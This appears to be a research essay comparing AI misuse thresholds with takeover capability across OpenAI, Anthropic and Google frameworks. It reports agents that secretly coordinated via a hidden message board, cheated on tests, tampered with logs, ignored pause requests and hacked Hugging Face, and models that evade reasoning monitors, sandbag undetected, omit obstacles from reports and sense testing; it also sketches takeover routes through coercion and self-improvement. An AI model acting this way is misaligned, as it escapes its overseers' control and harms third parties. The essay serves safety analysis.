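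The law is a weak explanation for the focus on misuse, because several companies had frameworks before the California and EU rules existed, and those rules also cover loss of control. OpenAI also extends its governance framework to some models it uses only internally, because they might circumvent oversight. Fear of liability could still lead companies to focus on misuse, because a court can more easily connect a company to a customer's attack than to a catastrophe with no precedent. However, OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise measurement, threat models and competition when they explain their choices, so the role of liability is a guess.

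The commercial explanation is more plausible. When a model crosses a misuse threshold, its developer can block some requests, vet some customers and keep selling it. The obvious response to a model that could take over is to stop running it, which is much worse for business. Mowshowitz complained that every precaution in OpenAI's 2025 framework also made good business sense, and he saw no sign of the company accepting a bad business decision for safety.

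Competition affects how strict the frameworks are. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change and remaining more protective than the rival. This is evidence of what companies do after a model crosses a threshold, but it does little to explain why they chose misuse thresholds. A company that cared only about sales would also have little reason to promise to halt development at its highest thresholds.

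### How misalignment entered the frameworks

The companies' first frameworks already included limits on AI conduct. According to Mowshowitz, a model could reach the "Critical" threshold for autonomy in OpenAI's first framework by surviving and replicating in the wild with minimal instruction, by copying itself out of the company, or by doing AI research entirely on its own. Anthropic's first policy had a replication threshold, and Google's first framework had a category for autonomy. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies removed or downgraded these limits.

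Google removed its autonomy category in February 2025, explaining that a new section on "deceptive alignment", its term for AI systems deliberately undermining human control, now covered most of the advanced risk. Google called this section exploratory and gave it two levels. The first was almost identical to its current level for stealth and situational awareness, and Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning as the safeguard. A model reached the second level when monitoring could no longer rule out the danger. Google had no safeguard for this level, though research was in progress.

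By April 2026, the first level had become a regular part of Google's framework, and the second had disappeared. Google classed automated research as a misuse risk in February 2025, but its 2026 framework also uses the research levels to cover severe harm from misalignment. Misalignment therefore gained a firmer place in the framework, though mostly through research ability, which serves as a measurable proxy.

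Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026, when it replaced its ladder of fixed safety levels with regular reports in which it explains how its models' capabilities, the threats and its safeguards fit together. It gave three reasons. Models had approached its thresholds without clearly crossing them, and this uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the protections it had planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

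Another reason in the policy, as GovAI describes it, is that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it forces the company to accept very costly protections or even a pause. This is a problem for any threshold that leaves room for judgement, and a takeover-capability threshold would leave more room than most.

The same revision added the category for sabotage by AI systems and removed references to nuclear weapons and cyber operations. It gave argument a larger role in Anthropic's policy but weakened one obligation to make an argument. Anthropic had previously committed that, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy replaced this commitment with a recommendation to the whole industry. GovAI was initially negative about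 the revision, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but came to think it was better for the company to admit its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't fulfill.

OpenAI has also moved towards arguments about individual systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach than its current framework. A month later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It calls full safety cases, the structured arguments used in fields such as aviation, an "aspirational north star".

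### Do measurable risks crowd out larger ones?

Critics object that OpenAI's criteria leave no room to trade measurability against severity. Suppose one risk has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people and good tests exist for it, while another has a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion and nobody can test for it. The expected deaths are 100 and 800,000. Even if the second probability is a thousand times too high, the expected deaths are still 800, yet only the first risk passes all five criteria. (These numbers are invented.)

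Mowshowitz thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that a company can describe in detail, especially dangers from autonomy. OpenAI's first framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of risk, but the 2025 version adds new dangers only once people have identified them. His objection is a serious one to using the 2025 framework against takeover, because a system that plans better than its developers could find a way to take over that they hadn't thought of.

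A measurable threshold can also come too late. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that a new generation takes perhaps four weeks. After three months, OpenAI would have models about three generations beyond the one that started the acceleration. Mowshowitz expects at least four, since each generation could speed up the next. The other test, whether OpenAI has a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning, but it is also very hard to meet.

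The best defense of the frameworks is that a threshold can't constrain a company if nobody can test whether a model has crossed it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that decisions become more ad hoc without limits set in advance. If no test could show that a model had crossed a takeover threshold, a company could always deny that it had, and critics could always insist that it had. Anthropic found it hard to make a convincing case to others even about biology, where it had many tests and an extensive laboratory trial.

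In its November proposal for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model could defeat people who were trying to stop it.

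By contrast, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold changed what the company did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitors check for unauthorised access by the model itself and for its attempts to defeat safeguards, so a threshold written mainly to address attackers also led to protection against misalignment.

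Companies have sometimes slowed down for other reasons. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a proactive step. A company can therefore act on a danger it can't measure well, but outsiders have less basis for insisting that it do so. Even a testable threshold may not constrain a company much. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) argues that OpenAI's framework guarantees no mitigation practices.

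The reply is convincing as an argument against using takeover capability itself as an automatic trigger, but much less so as a defence of downgrading autonomy and replication, because researchers could already test parts of those abilities. Mowshowitz cites RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication released the same week as the critique, and a report on it suggesting that models were already close to that ability. Given this evidence, OpenAI could have tracked replication as an early warning without first settling how it would lead to thousands of deaths.

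## Capabilities that count toward both limits

Companies test AI models for abilities that human attackers might use, and some of those abilities would also help a hostile AI system. Cyber capability is the clearest example. A criminal could rob a bank or shut down a hospital with a model that can break into well-defended computers. A misaligned model could use the same skill to escape its developer's computers, take over more hardware and disable the software that monitors it. Abilities in AI research and biology also matter for both dangers, though AI research matters more for takeover and biology more for misuse.

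### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what a model can do, so it used weaker safeguards than in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no known solution.

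Agents had already found ways round these restrictions during training in May. They used a shared internal service as a message board and to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. The staff leading the response to a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board, but they wiped it by rebuilding the service. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had made a new message board.

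*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the answers, partly by tampering with logs, and this effort led to the attack.

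The agents had read about ExploitGym online and expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. The agents still ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, other agents had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert that day, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

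Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes the security advocate Cris Thomas, who blames the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after warning signs. OpenAI's findings support much of his criticism. The company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

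The incident is informative about capability, even though better precautions might well have prevented the attack. Any argument that many copies of a model could take over depends on the copies finding one another and cooperating. Here, agents that OpenAI had started separately did both without being told to. They divided up the work, and some neglected their own exercises to gather access and credentials for the group. OpenAI thinks this pooling got them much further than any one agent might have gotten alone.

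Some agents refused on ethical grounds to take part in the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. The agents were trying to improve a test score rather than gain lasting power, and they depended on test runs that OpenAI could stop. The incident is therefore consistent with METR's finding in the spring that agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment against a determined developer, but it shows that they can do a great deal of damage before anyone tries to stop them.

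### Astra's Critical rating and the training pause

At the time of the incident, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached "Critical". A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The agents came close to this when they combined several previously unknown flaws to get into two companies' systems without human direction. But OpenAI's threshold applies to a model, and hundreds of agents working together produced this result.

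OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned in August that Astra, a model that had played no part in the incident, might be Critical. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

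After the incident, OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its research systems better and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller work but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) covered the announcement on 18 August. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused but kept some small experimental runs on hold.

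To explain the slowdown, OpenAI cited the incident, in which models acted against their developer's wishes, and early evidence from tests of Astra's skills. It responded to both by requiring safeguards against severe cyber harm, whether caused by malicious people using the model or by the model taking unauthorised actions of its own.

OpenAI guards against malicious users with refusals, automated classifiers and limits on who can use Astra for advanced security work. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can retry, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). This is one reason to use classifiers as well.

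OpenAI guards against Astra's own actions with alignment training and with monitors that check the model's reasoning and can stop its work. These safeguards also apply inside the company. Checks on users would not have prevented the July attack, which involved no malicious user.

### Testing whether Astra would repeat the attack

OpenAI built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Reaching this decoy, or honeypot, took about as much effort as solving one of the easier tasks. OpenAI wanted to see whether a model that kept failing at its assigned task would attack the off-limits target instead.

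Sol attempted this in 56% of one set of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, while the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. Different settings may explain the discrepancy, and Sol's rate is much higher than Astra's in every version. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

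The system card includes several related tests:

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted off-limits target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Interacted with a planted message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the board's improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misconduct flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

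These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like the July incident. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on decoys of this kind, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. But the main test used only two planted services, both in unusually hard hacking exercises, and neither model had its cyber safeguards. OpenAI warns that seeing no attacks doesn't prove that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

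A result of zero attacks also doesn't rule out rare failures. If the test had 300 independent runs (an invented number) and no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1,200 agents, that would be 12. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the second message board.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its written reasoning showed this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model's reasoning showed it, but that check would miss any suspicion the model didn't write down.

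OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does and includes less incriminating information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. These findings come mostly from tests in which testers had told the model to hide, so they show ability rather than inclination. They matter for the takeover threshold because METR's reassurance in the spring rested partly on models having to reason in readable text. They don't affect the Critical cyber rating, which Astra would have received for its hacking skill even if its reasoning had been fully transparent.

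### The self-improvement rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, and Astra was the first model with that rating to be released outside the company. To receive the rating, a model must be as useful to each OpenAI researcher as a very good engineering assistant.

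The ability to find better ways to train models gives most human attackers little direct help. Someone who wants to defraud pensioners, for example, doesn't need a better training method. The ability is far more useful to a government or company that already has large amounts of computing power.

A misaligned system inside an AI company would be better placed than either, because the hardware is already there and staff want the system to work on its successors. It could use that position to pass its aims on to later models.

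The High rating shows much less than this. An assistant can be extremely useful while people still choose the research questions, judge the results and decide which experiments get computing power. Even a large gain in engineering speed may have a modest overall effect. In a hypothetical project where engineering takes half the time, making that half three times faster would cut the total time to two thirds, so research would run 1.5 times as fast. The rating also doesn't measure whether a model could do research in secret or keep its hardware if the company tried to take it back.

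Other findings from the same card are more relevant to takeover. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and that it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Both new models were also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for acknowledging the self-improvement rating but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

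### Why biology matters more for misuse

A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible may regard a pandemic as success. For an AI system that wants power, causing one would be very risky while people still keep its hardware running. The system might threaten to release a pathogen to coerce governments, or release one after robots could replace human workers. In either case, it would also need someone or something to do the laboratory work.

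Biological skill therefore contributes less to takeover while AI systems still depend on people. This could change if the systems learn to run laboratories themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using three harmless organisms. This ability would count toward both limits, since an unskilled attacker could delegate the work and a hostile system would have less need to recruit or deceive a biologist. But a simulation leaves out many of the practical problems of a real laboratory, so success in a simulation is weak evidence that a model could do the real work.

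Turner also describes a test of scientific judgement, in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model couldn't have memorised them. An AI system would need good judgement to develop a new weapon without experts, and Anthropic found that one of its own models' weaknesses in biology was poor judgement about what is worth pursuing. So far there is little sign of a sudden jump in capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2's scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly on those for the Critical level, and he doubts that either model is Critical in biology.

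### People who use AI to seize power

A general, a head of government or the leadership of an AI company might use obedient AI systems to take control of a country, and perhaps eventually of the world. This is misuse, because people choose the goal and the AI does what they ask, but the outcome is a takeover in which nearly everyone else could permanently lose any say in how they live.

Seizing power with AI's help probably requires less capable AI than a takeover by the AI systems themselves. A president already has legal authority and an army, and a company's leaders already control its computers. AI systems acting alone would have to acquire such things while people tried to stop them. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove much of this protection against dictatorship,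 even if it could never have taken power for itself.

The usual safeguards, such as refusals and account checks, are designed for customers, but an insider may be able to switch them off or obtain a version of the model without them. Alignment training doesn't necessarily help either, because a model that is aligned in the sense of faithfully obeying its developer would also obey a developer planning a coup. Training models to refuse illegitimate orders is better, provided that no small group can secretly train the refusal away. To guard against that, companies could, for example, require several people to approve changes to a model's training and let outside auditors see the records.

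None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers people seizing power with AI. Anthropic has treated insiders mainly as a security problem. Its ASL-3 security standard, as revised in May 2025, required protection against basic insider threats but excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Excluding them was defensible for a standard aimed mostly at stopping people with little training from getting help with weapons. It leaves a serious gap when the danger is a seizure of power, because the people who control a model are the best placed to seize power with it.

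The reporting and review duties in Anthropic's current policy put some indirect pressure on its leaders. But a group willing to seize a government would probably be willing to break a company policy, so protection against such a group has to come partly from people the company doesn't employ.

### Misuse thresholds as a proxy for takeover capability

Astra is the best evidence that a misuse threshold can also protect against takeover. Its cyber rating led to monitoring of the model itself because the Critical level describes attacks that a model can carry out without a person guiding each step. A threshold based on help to novices would be a much poorer proxy for takeover capability, since a chatbot could cross it by answering questions well without being able to act on its own.

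Even a threshold for autonomous hacking leaves out most of what a takeover would require, including concealment, cooperation between copies, and the ability to keep power once people fight back. In July, cooperation and persistence turned a failed exercise into an attack on another company, and Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical, took part. OpenAI has started to measure some of this, including how often agents try to contact one another. On the decoy test, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about finding other agents, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

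Misuse uplift and takeover capability can also move in opposite directions. Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with a model that anyone can download. A new model that also gets them to 10% provides no uplift over the downloadable one, so it is below the misuse-uplift threshold if that model is the baseline. But the downloadable model does not reduce the new model's ability to attack on its own behalf, and defenders now have to guard against both.

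A Critical cyber rating is therefore a good reason to begin testing a model for concealment and cooperation, but a lower rating does not justify delaying those tests.

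## How far apart the two limits may lie

Nobody has measured how much more capable a company's models must become, after crossing a misuse-uplift threshold, before they could take over. Assessors have no test that locates the takeover-capability threshold, so every figure for the gap is a guess. People also express the gap in different units, which don't convert neatly into one another.

### Units for the gap

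The gap in calendar time matters most for planning, because passing a law or securing a data centre takes months or years. But it depends on how fast developers are moving as well as on how much capability separates the two limits. A one-year worldwide pause would add a year to the gap without making takeover any harder.

The gap between the two limits can be measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The limits are 1,000× apart if a model needs a thousand times as much effective compute to reach the takeover limit as to reach the misuse limit. This measure doesn't account for the speed of progress, which abilities the training improves, how many copies of the model are running, or what they can access. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities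 faster than ones that are hard to quantify. A tenfold increase in effective compute could therefore make a model much better at hacking but only slightly better at strategic judgement.

Another unit is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Going from 8-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of about 2,000 hours requires eight doublings (8 × 2^8 = 2,048). At an invented rate of one doubling every four months, that would take 32 months. Task length is easy to picture, but it can hide how much help the model got. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system attempting a takeover would not have that help,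 and people would be trying to stop it.

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to count the thresholds that companies announce their models have crossed. This gives the order in which models crossed the thresholds but not the distances between them, since the steps may differ in size. Each company also writes its own thresholds, and none of these thresholds marks the ability to take over.

### Thresholds that developers have declared crossed

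The table lists the main announcements from May 2025 to November 2026. Several record a precaution rather than a finding about what the model could do.

| Date | Developer | Announcement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons, for Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule the capability out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High rating for biology and chemistry, for ChatGPT agent | Precaution |
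| August 2025 | Google | Early-warning level for weapons uplift, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning only |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | First release of a model treated as High for cybersecurity | "Treated as" High |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | First Critical rating for cybersecurity, for Astra | Concluded that the model met the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for automated AI research met | The company's overall rate of progress |
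| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | First model released outside the company with a High rating for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra | Determined that the model met the threshold |

The announcements are getting closer together. About nine months passed between the first biology protections and the first High cyber rating, and about seven between High and Critical. The change was faster in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, gave none of its three models a High rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra received one just over four months later.

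These dates show when judgements were made, and other people sometimes judge differently. Some AI safety experts thought in July that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical, more than a month before the company gave any model that rating. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts also questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards that a High rating requires against misalignment when the company uses a model heavily for its own work.

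Some of the crossings came earlier than forecasters expected. A small prediction market from 2025, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, put the chance of a High self-improvement rating before 2027 at 31%. The earliest date with better than even odds was mid-2028. Events with a 31% chance happen often, so this one is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace.

No developer or evaluator appears to have concluded that a current system could take over. The most relevant recent judgement comes from METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research. METR formed this view in September from outside access and information supplied by Anthropic, which could review and edit the published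 summary. A model that could automate AI research might still be unable to take over. METR's more direct finding, that agents couldn't keep a rogue deployment going against a determined developer, dates from the spring and covers older models.

If no system has yet passed the takeover limit, the table implies a minimum gap between the two limits, and its size depends on which row marks the misuse limit. The gap is at least 18 months if measured from Anthropic's precaution in May 2025, and at least three months if measured from the first Critical cyber rating.

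### From distance to time

If the gap in effective compute were known, converting it to time would be easy:

years = log(distance) ÷ log(growth in effective compute per year)

Anthropic's figures of 9× yearly growth for a normal rate of progress and 81× for double that rate are illustrations, not measurements. The last column of the table adds an invented case in which growth starts at 9× a year and the rate of progress doubles every year, so growth reaches 81× in the second year and 6,561× in the third.

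| Distance between the limits | At 9× a year | At 81× a year | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30× | 1.5 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000× | 3.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 100,000× | 5.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |

Each tenfold increase in the gap adds about a year to the time needed to cross it at the normal rate of progress, and about six months at the doubled rate. Crossing a 100,000× gap therefore takes less than four years longer than crossing a 30× gap at the normal rate. If progress keeps accelerating, the 100,000× gap takes only twice as long to cross as the 30× gap.

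METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of the actual rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic were really improving its models at 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If the normal rate is 9× a year, closing a 1,000× gap would take 2.4 years at 1.3 times that rate and just over one year at 3 times.

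That conversion assumes that each point on the index takes the same multiple of effective compute, which may be wrong. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks that have clear answers, and most steps of a takeover would not. METR's lower figure of 1.4×, which includes models from all developers, would lengthen the 1,000× gap to about 2.2 years. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

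Small differences in the rate hardly affect how long the gap takes to close, but they can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below 2× in the public version but called a speed-up above 2× plausible in the private one. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97× from one of the company's indicators. At 1.97 times the normal rate, a 1,000× gap would close about nine days later than at double the normal rate.

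The same arithmetic converts the minimum gap of 18 months into a rough minimum distance in effective compute, which grows 27-fold in 18 months at the normal rate. If progress doubled at the end of October 2025, growth since May 2025 would be closer to 290-fold. If Opus 4 reached the misuse limit and the takeover limit was only 30× further on, a system should have reached the takeover limit by about now. Either the gap is larger, the misuse limit came after Opus 4, progress has been slower than in Anthropic's example, or a system has passed the takeover limit without anyone noticing. The last is the least likely, because models still struggle with long work that nobody checks, but it could be hard to exclude if a model can tell when it is being tested.

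### One missing skill against many

The case for a wide gap is that a human attacker may need much less from an AI system than the system would need to take over. A human attacker may already have money, a laboratory, accomplices and a plan, and lack only one skill. An AI system trying to take over would need to succeed in many areas at once while people opposed it.

Suppose a takeover requires six abilities, and models become good enough at each one at a different level of effective compute: hacking at 1 unit, concealment at 3, planning against opponents at 10, persuasion at 30, coordination among copies at 300, and control of physical industry at 1,000. These numbers are invented. A criminal who lacks only hacking skill gets dangerous help at 1 unit, while a takeover that needs all six abilities isn't possible until 1,000. The gap between the two limits is then as wide as the spread between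 a model's best and worst relevant abilities, and current models' abilities are very uneven.

Failure also affects the two kinds of attacker differently. If a hundred criminals try to break into hospitals and 99 fail, the public still suffers an attack. An AI system whose first serious takeover attempt fails would probably face a worldwide search for its copies, so it needs a higher chance of success on that attempt than any one of the criminals does.

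Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument suggesting that the misuse limit may lie far below the takeover limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has over the world. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and think people can keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They don't estimate the distance between the two limits. But if takeover requires power that people have to hand over or fail to defend, a model could greatly help criminals for many years before it could take over.

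OpenAI's data on its own researchers gives this view some support. Help Net Security reports that agents took on longer and more complex work between January and August 2026, but researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. That may reflect habit or a wish to stay in charge, as well as the agents' limits. Researchers also intervened often on difficult tasks, which is better evidence because they presumably step in mostly when an agent is stuck or going wrong.

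Slow adoption gives much less reason for confidence inside AI companies than in the rest of the economy. A hospital may take ten years to rely on an AI system, but AI developers have given agents access to their code and computers within months. If the most likely route to takeover starts inside a developer, slow adoption elsewhere protects people less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

### Why the gap could be short

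Pachocki gives the best reason to doubt that the weakest ability determines when takeover becomes possible. He argues that an AI system doesn't have to match all human abilities to be very dangerous and "just needs to surpass enough of them". In the invented example, if strength in the first four abilities can make up for weakness in the other two, takeover becomes possible at 30 units instead of 1,000.

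In his essay, Pachocki expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, which would let them affect much of the world without a body. He also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people's cooperation by bargaining, trickery or blackmail. An AI system that can't run a factory might therefore make up for that weakness by paying or threatening people who can. This seems plausible for individual tasks but less convincing as a way to keep power, since a system that coerces thousands of people needs all of them to stay afraid, and any of them could inform on it.

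Shared capabilities and large numbers of copies also bring the two limits closer together. The hacking skill that earned Astra its Critical rating would help with both misuse and takeover, and a developer that can run one copy of a dangerous model can usually run many. The first model that is very useful to attackers could therefore already have much of what a takeover requires.

Automated research shortens the time between the two limits without necessarily changing the gap in capability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company's internal results make him strongly expect that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He thinks the next few years are likely to bring jumps at least as large as those since 2023. He has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but he also describes self-improvement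 as the focus of OpenAI's research, so his forecast is partly a statement of the company's goals.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, puts dates on a similar idea. In the story, an AI system could give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons in late 2025, and by the end of 2027 automated research has produced systems far beyond human ability. The two limits are therefore at most about two years apart in the scenario. The scenario shows that a short gap is coherent, but its dates depend heavily on how much AI systems speed up research.

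METR's findings suggest that even partial automation can speed up research considerably. If total progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times the old rate and about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, as METR tentatively guesses, then AI accounts for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks factors other than AI also contributed in late 2025.

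Hardware may limit how far this goes, because AI researchers can improve algorithms much sooner than they can build chip factories. Suppose computing power keeps growing threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, while algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, twice their usual exponential rate. Total growth is then 27× a year (3 × 9), and crossing a 1,000× gap takes 2.1 years. Reaching 81× a year would require algorithms to improve 27-fold a year, three times their usual rate. That isn't impossible, and Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

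A short gap in time is better supported than a short gap in effective compute. Measurements of research speed, though rough, suggest that the gap in time is short. Whether the gap in effective compute is also short depends on whether hacking and persuasion can make up for missing abilities, which nobody has tested at anything near the necessary scale.

### Both limits can move

The distance between the limits can also change while models stay the same. Carlsmith's range of useful but safe capability ends at the takeover limit. He warns that the best models in that range may lack a route to power only because of people's countermeasures. If those countermeasures fail, a model that was below the limit is suddenly above it. He is especially unsure that people could benefit from the range for long.

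Some changes mainly affect one limit. Better screening of orders for dangerous biological materials raises the misuse limit by making a human attacker's task harder, but does little about an AI system that works through computers. Giving AI systems control of weapons or a developer's security lowers the takeover limit without helping ordinary criminals. More secure software raises both limits. Carlsmith suggests that AI labour could radically improve security if it could prove mathematically that enough of the world's code behaves as intended (formal verification).

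Some changes of this kind could reverse the order. Suppose the misuse limit for cyberattacks is at 1 unit of effective compute and the takeover limit is at 1,000. Better software security then raises them to 50 and 5,000. If governments and companies go on to hand AI systems so much control that the takeover limit falls to 30, models could take over before they gave criminals meaningful help with cyberattacks. (These numbers are invented, and such a large fall would take extraordinary carelessness.)

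The order also depends on which misuse threshold people mean. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met, but judged that its newest model still fell short of the higher biology threshold, which covers new weapons. If rapid progress in AI research leads to takeover capability before models can replace the world's best weapons specialists, the takeover limit will fall between the lower and higher biology thresholds.

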